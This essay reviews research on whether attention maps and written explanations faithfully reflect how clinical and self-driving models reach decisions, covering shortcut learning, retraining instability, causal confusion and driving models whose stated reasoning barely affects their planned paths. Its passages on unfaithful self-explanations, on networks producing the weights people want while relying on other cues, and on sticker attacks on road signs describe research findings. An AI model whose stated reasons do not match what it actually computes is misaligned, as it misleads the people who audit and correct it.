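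### A diabetes model that seemed to overlook blood sugar

*Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) classifies who had diabetes, a problem where doctors already know which variables should matter. It uses 128 variables from a Korean health survey of 33,065 people, deliberately including fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes.

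They trained four attention models, two with a single attention layer and two with 20. One model of each kind treated its attention weights as uncertain, as in the earlier design by Heo, Lee and colleagues. All four were accurate, with AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.976, though a network without attention did slightly better (0.977).

Fasting glucose wasn't among the six variables with the most attention in any of the four models. The amount a person walked was in the top six for all four, and influenza vaccination was in the top six for two. Other variables in the top six included home ownership and whether someone received a basic living allowance. Kim and colleagues suggest that walking and vaccination may reflect how people with diabetes look after their health. This is possible because the task was to recognise existing diabetes, including in people already under treatment, not to predict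 who would develop it.

The researchers trained each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, and compared the attention weights.

| Type of model | Average correlation between training runs | Concentration of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.236 (one layer), 0.048 (20 layers) |
| Uncertain attention | 0.99 and 0.66 | 0.01 (both models) |

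The concentration measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared weights. If attention is spread evenly over n variables, the index is 1/n. A value of 0.236 therefore corresponds to attention spread evenly over about four variables, and 0.01 to about 100 of the 128.

The ordinary models concentrated on fewer variables, but these variables differed between runs, even though any two training sets shared most of their people. This looks like a larger-scale version of the problem with two inputs that always match, since age, blood pressure, medication and habits probably carry overlapping information about diabetes.

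The uncertain models were much more consistent, mostly because their training included a penalty that pulled the average scores towards zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. Walking still received 5 per cent of the attention in both, far more than most variables. If nearly all the other weights are small and similar, one or two that stand out in every run are enough to produce a high correlation. A doctor might mistake a correlation of 0.99 for evidence that the model had found the true risk factors.

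This study doesn't show that attention models fail to use blood sugar. Kim and colleagues compared attention with how much each variable differed between people with and without diabetes. Those differences describe the data but don't show which variables the model relied on. The study also didn't test whether removing glucose changed the predictions.

Missing values are a more basic problem. The researchers scaled the real values to lie between 0 and 1 but coded each missing value as 99,999. In the basic design they describe, the network multiplies each input by its attention weight and adds up the results. A missing value with a weight of 0.01 would add about 1,000 to the sum, while a real value with all the attention would add at most 1. To prevent this, the network would have to give almost no weight to a variable whenever it was missing, or else treat its absence as a clue. Among the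 variables with missing values, about 10 per cent of values were missing on average, so this could have distorted the weights considerably.

The same coding may have affected the comparison. Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is higher in people with diabetes, but the reported difference was strongly negative, as if it were lower. The most likely reason is that more people without diabetes had not taken the test and so had a value of 99,999. The six variables that differed most between the groups also included two survey weights, which correct for how the survey sampled households and do not measure health.

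Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their coding isn't robust and that results from one group of people may not generalise. The study is good evidence that attention can change greatly between training runs while accuracy stays high, but weak evidence about whether the maps were faithful. The instability fits Heo and colleagues' first cause, though it comes less from the number of people than from how the data were coded and how many variables overlap.

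### The same patient, a different risk

Even a perfect explanation of a risk score would be of limited use if retraining the model gave the patient a different score. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues measured how much retraining changes scores in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), using records from Stanford's hospitals. They predicted who would have an emergency admission within 30 days, and separately predicted admissions due to chronic lung disease, diabetes and heart failure.

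The researchers' neural networks didn't use attention, so the results concern predictions, not attention maps. The researchers trained each model ten times on the same data with different random seeds, then used Kendall's tau to compare how the runs ranked patients by risk. The table also gives the number of positive examples (predictions followed by such an admission) in the data used to develop the models.

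| Reason for admission | Positive examples | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 104,123 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Chronic lung disease | 1,228 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 701 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Heart failure | 2,369 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.59 means two runs of the diabetes network ranked about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders. For logistic regression, the figure was about one in twenty. If a care manager can call only the patients at highest risk, who gets a call depends partly on the random seed. Among the 30 patients with the highest predicted risk of any emergency admission, the gender composition varied between runs by about 10 percentage points on average.

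The diabetes model had over five million examples, but only 701 were positive. This shows why "quantity of data" can be misleading in medicine, where a large set of records may contain very few cases of the outcome. The number of cases isn't the whole explanation, though, since the lung disease model had only 1,228 positive examples and was very stable.

Averaging the predictions of ten networks helped. For emergency admissions, it raised tau from 0.93 to 0.98 and halved the variation in gender without changing the AUROC. But if the ten networks used attention, each would have its own map, and the average of those maps could highlight both age and kidney function even if each network relied mainly on only one of them. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues also note that ten networks require more memory and storage.

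### Asthma, hospital markers and other shortcuts

A stable model can still have learned the wrong rule. The best-known case in medicine began in the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

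In 2015, Caruana and colleagues explained why pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate. A hospital that took asthma as a sign of low risk and sent these patients home would deprive them of that treatment. The researchers decided against using the neural networks because they couldn't check whether the networks had learned to link asthma with low risk, or had learned other rules like it.

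Attention weights might not have helped much. A large weight on asthma would look the same whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. Most doctors would expect it to raise the risk and find the weight reassuring. RETAIN's contributions could show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. So could the model that Caruana and colleagues built, which adds up a separate curve for each variable. They found the asthma pattern in that model, where a doctor could see it and correct it.

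In another example, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model that only recognised the source would therefore have detected pneumonia with an AUROC of about 0.86. The trained network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. One visible clue to the source was the metal marker that radiographers place at the edge of the X-ray.

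DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned, and performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

The labels can also be consistently wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researcher Jenna Wiens gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from such data that women have a lower risk. As with the clerk's labels, a test set with the same errors wouldn't reveal the mistake.

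All these cases illustrate the first cause, specifically the quality of the data. The problem persists in newer models. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) lists leakage from coding artefacts as a concern for BEHRT and Med-BERT, two transformers trained on structured records from very large numbers of patients. For example, a clinic might enter a code for a follow-up test only when a doctor already suspects the disease, so a model could "predict" the diagnosis from the doctor's suspicion.

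### Are there non-robust features in health records?

None of the studies of health records above shows that a model relied on non-robust features. The asthma rule isn't an example, because anyone can read the word "asthma" in a record, and a doctor would notice if someone removed it. The metal marker isn't an example either, because it is also easy to see and its removal would be noticed. A network might recognise a hospital from faint traces of its scanner. Those traces would be a better candidate, but lower accuracy at another hospital doesn't show which clue the network used.

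The definition is harder to apply to records than to photographs. In RETAIN's data, a code is either present or absent, so the smallest change adds or removes a whole diagnosis, drug or procedure. Laboratory results can change by smaller amounts. Suppose the hundred weak clues from the earlier example are test results, and a model averages them. An error that shifts every result by 0.1 standard deviations in the harmful direction lowers the model's accuracy from 99.9 to about 98 per cent, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations makes the model no better than guessing.

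Whether such a model counts as non-robust therefore depends on how large a shift a doctor would overlook. Random measurement errors would mostly cancel out in the average, so they would do much less damage. New laboratory equipment might shift many results at once, but probably not all in the direction that misleads the model.

Researchers could look for non-robust features in health records by adapting the experiment with wrongly labelled pictures. They would keep each change to a record within normal measurement error and test the new model on real outcomes. Until someone has good evidence of this kind, the second cause is a reasonable hypothesis for medical images but largely speculative for health records.

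### What clinicians do with an explanation

If a map shows that a model has learned a shortcut, a doctor might notice and ignore the model's advice. Regulators have some hope that this will happen. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They studied descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some participants saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Each participant saw predictions from both normal models and deliberately biased ones.

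One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The maps therefore highlighted areas outside the lungs, even though pneumonia is a lung infection.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
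| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to clinicians' accuracy of 73 per cent without AI. The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a benefit of 7.2 points to a further loss of 2.7. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

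This study tested the letterhead problem from the imaginary hospital on real clinicians. The maps pointed to a real fault in the model, but many clinicians still followed its bad advice. Part of the difficulty may be that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted collarbone that the model was estimating age. Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

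The result comes from heat maps of X-rays, so it applies to attention weights over a health record only by analogy. A list with "age" at the top would be easier to understand than a heat map, but it would also be easier to accept when wrong, because age is a risk factor for many diseases.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the three versions in that order, so some may have settled on an answer before the map appeared.

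*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people trust the advice more would have raised accuracy in that test, including a false but convincing explanation.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested such false explanations directly by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature without telling the physicians. The shuffled explanations were unfaithful to the model, whereas Jabbour and colleagues tested a bad model with a reasonably informative map. The insulin study's ten cases are too few to establish how often doctors would notice a false explanation.

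### How recent reviews treat attention

Medical writers have become more careful about attention, at least in principle. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, state that attention weights "are not feature importance scores" and that confusing the two is common in clinical AI. They write that if a model gives a large weight to one moment in a recording of brain activity, an anaesthetist can't conclude that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia.

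But the same review credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for such recordings, because one model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, as physiology would suggest. This agreement with physiology makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful to how the model made its prediction. The review makes the same distinction for image heat maps, which it says can look anatomically sensible without being faithful.

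In *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu (2026) say the reliability of attention is debated, yet they recommend models like RETAIN with "clear attention maps" for following cancer treatment over time. Their more useful advice is to test whether an explanation matches the model's calculations, stays stable across samples of patients, and improves doctors' decisions.

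In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026) describe attention displays as one exploratory tool among several. They plan to have clinical experts judge whether the highlighted patterns are informative or only look plausible. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, the experts' approval can't show that the model used those patterns to make its predictions.

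Many medical researchers now use SHAP instead, which estimates each variable's average effect on a prediction across different combinations of the other variables. According to Wang and colleagues, it is the dominant method in their field. SHAP works with any model and shows whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction. But it can still divide credit arbitrarily between two variables that carry much the same information, such as creatinine and the estimate of kidney function that doctors calculate from it.

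Wang and colleagues also found no trial showing that adding explanations to a model's advice improves outcomes for surgical patients. They suggest first asking whether a problem needs a complex model, since logistic regression has performed nearly as well as more complex models in several studies of anaesthesia, as it did on the clinical notes. A logistic regression trained on the pneumonia records could still learn the misleading rule about asthma, but a doctor could see the negative coefficient for asthma and question it.

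## What goes wrong in autonomous driving?

The other safety-critical field that Heo and colleagues mention is autonomous driving, for which they cite *Deep Steering* by Chi and Mu (2017). *Deep Steering* presents a network that predicts the angle of the steering wheel from forward-facing camera video. The network takes in 15 frames at a time, along with its own previous predictions of wheel angle, speed and torque. On a recorded test drive, its typical error was 0.064, compared with 0.208 for a rule that always steers straight ahead.

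The network has no attention weights. To explain its predictions, Chi and Mu averaged the activations in each convolutional layer and combined the averages, layer by layer, into a heat map of the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, nearby cars and, in one case, the outline of a valley. Chi and Mu took the strong responses to lanes and cars as a sign that the network had learned what matters, but they didn't cover up a highlighted area to see whether the steering changed. They argue that people need to understand how a driving model works, so the citation supports the claim that explanations matter in autonomous driving, but not the claim that the explanations are incorrect or unintelligible.

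Another of their results is a reason to be suspicious of the network. When they cropped the top, mostly sky, from every frame and trained on the rest, the error rose from 0.065 to 0.107. They suggest that the top contains useful information about the road far ahead. It might also contain skylines that help only on the recorded roads, and their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

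### Covering up what the network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017) ran the missing test the same year, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, on a network with real attention weights. Their network shrinks each camera image to 80 by 160 pixels and turns it into a grid of 200 vectors. A recurrent network, which remembers earlier frames, gives each vector a softmax weight. The network multiplies each vector by its weight, places the 200 results side by side instead of adding them up, and uses them to predict how sharply the car should turn.

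A second stage checks the resulting map:

1. Enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the image, and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the image, with more of them where the attention is high.
3. Group points that lie close together, both within a frame and across successive frames, and draw an outline around each group. Kim and Canny call these areas blobs.
4. Black out the pixels inside one blob, run the network again and measure the effect.
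5. Keep the blobs that had an effect and delete the others from the map.

In one set of recordings, 62 per cent of the blobs had no effect on the steering, and in another the figure was 58 per cent. A passenger shown an unfiltered map with five highlighted areas would typically see about three that had nothing to do with the steering. Kim and Canny's explanation is that attention has to select everything that might matter, and later layers determine what affects the steering. For example, their network attends to bushes in places where road signs often stand. On this account, a large weight shows that an area was possibly relevant but doesn't show that the network used it.

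The percentages are rough. They count blobs, so they don't measure how much of the total attention was wasted, and Kim and Canny don't state how large a change counted as an effect. Covering one blob at a time can also delete useful areas that duplicate each other, such as the lane markings on the left and right.

Kim and Canny describe the test sometimes as a change in the network's output and sometimes as a loss of accuracy, and the choice affects which areas the filter deletes. A filter that measures only lost accuracy will delete a shadow that pulls the car towards the kerb, because the steering improves without it, even though an engineer would want to see that area.

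The attention map also depends partly on a training setting, chosen by the designers, that encourages the network to spread its attention more widely. Kim and Canny's example maps differ visibly at the three strengths they tried. Accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one of these maps to another, since the average steering errors on that set of recordings were 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

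### Braking because the brake light is on

Kim and Canny's network only steered, and they left out frames in which the car was nearly stationary. Braking and starting bring a different problem, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with an imaginary car. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, from pictures that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as a cause.

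An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this rule. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 frames, in which the driver brakes 100 times for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the first frame of each braking manoeuvre and the first frame after it. It makes 200 mistakes, so it is 98 per cent accurate, and it does just as well on other recordings of the same driver.

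On the road, the network itself controls the brake. The light is off when the car sets out, so the network doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the car never brakes.

Ten times as many recordings would not help, because the rule would make 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 frames and still be 98 per cent accurate. Switching the light on and off at random while the human drives would help, because the driver would ignore it and the rule would be right only half the time. Hiding the dashboard would also work. The rule is a shortcut like the source tag on the horse pictures, except that the network's own actions break the correlation as soon as it starts driving.

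De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simulated control tasks and video games. They trained networks to copy an expert player, with and without information about the player's previous action. In Pong, this information was a small number in a corner of the screen. Without the information, the networks approached the expert's score as they were given more demonstrations. With it, they needed many more demonstrations or never caught up, depending on the task. More data of the same kind can therefore sometimes help, probably because it contains more of the rare moments when the player changes what they are doing, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. In Pong, the networks that saw the number predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the networks that didn't, but played worse.

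As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues built a network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They ran it with different subsets and favoured the inputs that went with high scores. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the right inputs and exclude the previous action. They hadn't yet tried this in realistic driving, where a failed attempt could be a crash and would have to take place in a simulator.

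They also reprint another group's results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which otherwise identical networks learned to drive either with or without a record of where the car had just been.

| Information about the car's past positions | Error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Left out | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

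The network with more information predicted human driving better but needed more than twice as many interventions. The difference in collisions is less certain than it looks, because the counts varied a lot around their averages (by 5.72 and 2.55).

### Copying the last action

Drivers mostly go on doing what they were doing, so a car's past actions help predict its next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only once in the recording, but a car that follows it never sets off. The network doesn't need to be given the previous action, because it can infer it by comparing two successive frames.

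Their measurements come from six simulated robots, not cars. They trained a separate network to predict a robot's next action using only its previous nine actions. For a humanoid robot, the average squared error was 0.693 when the expert was in control and 0.018 when the imitator was. For a two-legged walker, the errors were 0.0247 and 0.0046. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and the greater the difference, the worse the imitator tended to perform. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

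*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports the same behavior in simulated cars. In the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next moment. The networks received the car's speed as an input and learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so the cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The paper calls this the inertia problem. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the problem is worst in models that receive the car's speed or previous commands as input.

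Codevilla and colleagues also found that adding more recordings helped less and less, and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Most driving is uneventful, so the added recordings are mostly uneventful too. To reduce the inertia problem, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, a task for which traffic lights and free road are useful cues.

An attention map might show that the network relies on the brake light, because the light is visible in the image, but it can't show that the network relies on the car's speed if the speed enters the network as a separate number. The attention weights over the image must still sum to 1, so they have to fall somewhere, and they may well fall on the traffic light. A passenger would then conclude that the car is waiting for green, when the network is keeping it stopped because it was already stopped.

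Chi and Mu's network could similarly copy its own previous outputs, because it receives them as input. Its error rose from 0.064 to 0.073 when Chi and Mu removed this input, which could mean that the network made good use of its previous outputs or that it partly copied them. They tested it only on recordings, where a network can copy its previous outputs and still have a low error.

### Stickers on a road sign

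All of this falls under Heo and colleagues' first cause, flawed training data. The evidence in driving for their second cause, non-robust features, comes from deliberate attacks. Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by changing the picture very slightly, or by putting stickers or printed patterns on the sign itself.

The printed attacks are only loosely connected to non-robust features. A driver can see a sticker on a stop sign without mistaking the sign for a speed limit. The attacks therefore show that a network can depend on details people ignore, but not that it depends on details people can't perceive. They also don't show how often such details determine what a car does when nobody is attacking it. A moving car's cameras also capture a sign from many distances and angles, and the car may have a map or other sensors to check against.

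Even if these attacks are rare, they show a limit of attention maps. If stickers make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, its attention may still fall on the sign, and the map could look as sensible as before. Kim and Canny's filter wouldn't help, because covering the sign would change the output with or without the stickers. As with the dog's head, the map shows which area mattered but not what the network classified it as.

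### Cars that explain themselves in words

A written explanation could fill that gap, since it can include both the sign and its meaning. Several recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write out brief reasoning before they plan a path. For example, a model might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. This reasoning is easy to understand, but it may still be unfaithful.

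Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with different information missing. Removing the car's own speed, recent positions and navigation instructions made planning much worse, but removing the written reasoning made little difference. A model given only the speed, positions and instructions, with no camera or reasoning, planned at least as well as the complete model. These much larger networks seem to have the same copying habit.

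The attention weights were consistent with these results. While generating the planned path, the models attended mainly to the text about speed, positions and navigation, and less to the images and the reasoning. This is some evidence that attention can be used to compare a few large blocks of input, which is a much coarser task than ranking single words.

The way Song and colleagues made their training data may have contributed to the disconnect. They showed a language model, GPT-4.1, the path that the human driver went on to take and told it to write reasoning that explained that path. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 examples and sent back only two. But an explanation written to fit a known outcome can be logical without being the driver's reason, and a model trained on such examples learns to write good justifications.

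Because Song and colleagues trained a new model for each condition, their results don't show whether a particular model uses its own reasoning. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four published models by editing the reasoning and leaving everything else the same. Some edits changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and others deleted the text.

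The table gives the average shift in the planned path, after subtracting the shift caused by a harmless rewording. It is expressed as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. The last column shows how often the path ended on the side named in the model's unedited reasoning.

| Model | Test scenes | Text deleted | Decision changed | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
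| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 19.0% | 8.3% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 10.1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 7.4% | −0.7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 14.9% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 19.5% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasoning text predicts well which way the car will go, but changing its content affects the path less than removing it. The text and the path probably both depend on a common source, such as the driving instructions the model also receives. Changing the decision in ORION's text didn't affect its path at all, which is less surprising because its planner doesn't receive the text directly.

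The two Alpamayo models showed the opposite pattern. Changing the decision moved their paths more than deleting the text did, but the stated side matched the path only about half the time, which is no better than chance. This comparison may be too harsh, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it was pointing, especially if the nudge is small.

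Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, partly because changing the decision had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme comparison. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision moved the path by about 0.6 metres on average and 2.1 metres at its end, which is a lot if the decision was about steering slightly around a parked lorry. The evidence for a weak link is stronger in AutoVLA and ORION, because the meaning of the text mattered less than whether there was any text.

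The researchers also edited the camera images to remove an object that appeared in the model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning never described the removed object as present, so the text does depend on the camera images. In some cases, though, the stated manoeuvre changed while the planned path stayed nearly the same.

A model can drive better without giving better reasons for its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after a training stage that rewards good driving. An annotator judged the reasoning in 200 scenes. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

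They then trained a model with a second network, Pinocchio, that scores whether the description fits the picture, whether the justification fits the description, and so on to the path. This raised their faithfulness score by 4 per cent over a method that rewards only agreement between words and actions, and by 18 per cent over one that rewards only accurate paths. In artificial scenes with rare hazards, the model also responded 1.6 times as much as an existing model when the researchers changed the scene.

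The response to changed scenes is the more convincing result because, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can write an explanation that is perfectly consistent with its path and still compute the path in a different way. AutoVLA is close to an example, since its explanations usually match its path but the path depends little on their content.

These three studies tested research models on recorded or edited scenes, so we can't infer from them how faithful the explanations are in any car in public service. Kim and Canny intended explanations for insurers and the police as well as passengers and developers. If a car brakes hard and causes a collision, an investigator can't rely on a log entry that attributes the braking to a pedestrian, or on a heat map that highlights the pedestrian. The investigator would need to rerun those seconds without the pedestrian, using the car's own software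 and sensor data, including its speed and previous commands, to see whether the car still brakes.

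## Does it help when people correct a model's attention?

Heo and colleagues thought that users should be able to correct an explanation as well as accept or reject it. In their system, Interactive Attention Learning, experts mark the attention weights that seem wrong, and the network then changes how it divides its attention. This could make up for poor training data, because a doctor knows things that a hospital's records don't contain. But a network might learn to produce the weights that people want while its predictions still depend on something else.

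### How Interactive Attention Learning works

The system starts with a trained network, based on RETAIN, that gives weights both to points in time and to individual variables. Each round of correction has four steps:

1. **Choose the cases.** Nobody can check the attention for every patient, so a program ranks the training cases by how much harm they are likely to do. It can rank them by uncertainty, meaning how much the prediction varies when the network makes it many times with random variation. Or it can use an *influence function*, which estimates how the worst errors on a separate set of cases would change if the network had never seen a given training case.
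2. **Choose the variables.** Within each chosen case, the program ranks the variables by uncertainty, by influence, or by how much the prediction changes when one attention weight becomes zero.
3. **Collect the marks.** An expert sees the weights as bars or as a map and marks each one "attend", "do not attend" or "I don't know".
4. **Update the attention.** A component called a neural attention process summarises all the marks, and the network uses this summary as an extra input when it computes attention.

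The zeroed-weight score for variable d at time t is

ψ = ŷ − ŷ₋(t,d), with ŷ = h(Σₛ βₛ(γₛ ⊙ vₛ))

Here βₛ is the weight on time s, γₛ contains the weights on the variables at that time, vₛ contains the variables' values after a learned transformation, and h is the output layer. The term ŷ₋(t,d) is the same prediction with the weight on variable d at time t set to zero.

For example, suppose a patient has had one check-up, and that age contributes 0.8 to the total and smoking 0.1. The total of 0.9 gives a predicted risk of 0.711. Removing the weight on age lowers the risk to 0.525, and removing the weight on smoking lowers it to 0.690. The scores are therefore 0.186 for age and 0.021 for smoking, so the doctor sees age first.

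A high score means that a weight has a large effect, but the doctor still has to judge whether the weight is wrong. Like RETAIN's contributions, the score also doesn't show what would happen if age were missing from the record.

The neural attention process encodes each marked case, averages the encodings, and draws the summary from a normal distribution that depends on this average. New marks change the average, so they can change the attention without changing the network's parameters. To prepare the network for this, Heo and colleagues train it on random subsets of the marks. They keep the rest of the network fixed, which saves time and makes the network less likely to overfit to a few corrections.

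According to jayheo's code page for *Cost-Effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Processes*, an update on the heart failure task took about 9 seconds, compared with 31 to 47 seconds for two systems that retrain their attention. Ranking the variables also reduced the annotators' average response time on that task, from 204 to 156 seconds in the first round.

### What the corrections achieved

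The table compares RETAIN, which received no corrections, with the new system. In the "random" column, the program randomly picked the cases and variables for people to correct, but the corrections were genuine.

| Task | RETAIN | Corrections, random choice | Corrections, ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (AUROC) | 0.607 | 0.641 | 0.661 |
| Cerebral infarction (AUROC) | 0.639 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
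| Cardiovascular disease (AUROC) | 0.602 | 0.628 | 0.637 |
| Squat posture (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The system with ranked corrections did best on all four tasks, and on house prices the ranking reduced the average error from 20.6 to 18.4 per cent. On heart failure, 100 ranked examples gave about the same performance as 400 random ones. Some of the differences are small, though. For cardiovascular disease, ranking raised the score by 0.009, which is less than the reported spread of 0.01 to 0.02.

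It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement over RETAIN, from 0.607 to 0.641, came from the corrections. RETAIN doesn't have a neural attention process, so part of the gain may come from the new attention mechanism. Heo and colleagues report that random corrections brought only marginal increases over four rounds.

Even the best heart failure model is a weak basis for medical decisions. Its AUROC is 0.661, so given one patient who had the predicted outcome and one who didn't, it ranks the wrong patient as higher risk about a third of the time.

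The paper's worked example is the 30-year-old patient whose doctors objected to the weight the network gave her age. They also thought it gave too much weight to her cholesterol readings, which were unremarkable, and too little to her smoking. At first the network wrongly predicted that she wouldn't develop cardiovascular disease. After two rounds of corrections, it gave less weight to age and cholesterol and much more to smoking, and correctly predicted that she would.

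The doctors' objection to age is debatable. Being 30 doesn't explain why someone develops cardiovascular disease, but it is good evidence that a person won't develop it. An attention weight can reflect evidence for or against disease, and the doctors' marks don't distinguish between the two. A network that learns to ignore youth may do better on this patient but worse on the many 30-year-olds who stay healthy.

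Heo and colleagues treat the doctors' opinion as the correct answer and conclude that their system produces "more human-interpretable attentions". In the main text, they don't test whether the corrected weights are more faithful, or whether meaningless corrections would have helped as much.

### Corrections that point to the wrong place

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran that kind of control on networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks often guess from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most questions about the colour of bananas is "yellow", a network can do well without using the picture. The researchers used a test set in which the common answers differ from those in training, so guessing this way leads to mistakes.

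The methods HINT and SCR train a network to be most sensitive to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. They work on gradients, not attention weights, but the idea is the same. Shrestha and colleagues trained some networks with the human guidance, some with guidance that pointed to the irrelevant parts, and some with random guidance.

| Guidance | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
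|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant parts | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The improvement of eight or nine points did not depend on where people had told the networks to look. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training objective disrupts the networks' habit of guessing from the question. As they expected, accuracy on the training data fell, from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent for HINT with human guidance. A much cruder method penalised the network for giving any answer on 1 per cent of the examples, and it reached 48.9 per cent on the test.

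Human guidance had some effect on which regions the networks used. With HINT, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for about 30 per cent of the correct answers, a higher share than with irrelevant or random guidance. But the networks' accuracy did not reflect this difference.

We can't assume that the same thing happened with Interactive Attention Learning, which uses a different method and different data. To find out, Heo and colleagues could have shuffled the doctors' marks among patients and repeated the training. If the AUROC had risen just as much, the doctors' knowledge couldn't have caused the improvement.

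### Supplying what the data lack

There is better evidence that people can help when they know that a particular input is misleading. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark inputs as irrelevant and then train a network to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

A is 1 for an input that someone marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the gradient of the network's summed log probabilities with respect to that input. The middle term therefore penalises the network for responding to marked inputs, and the last term keeps its parameters θ small.

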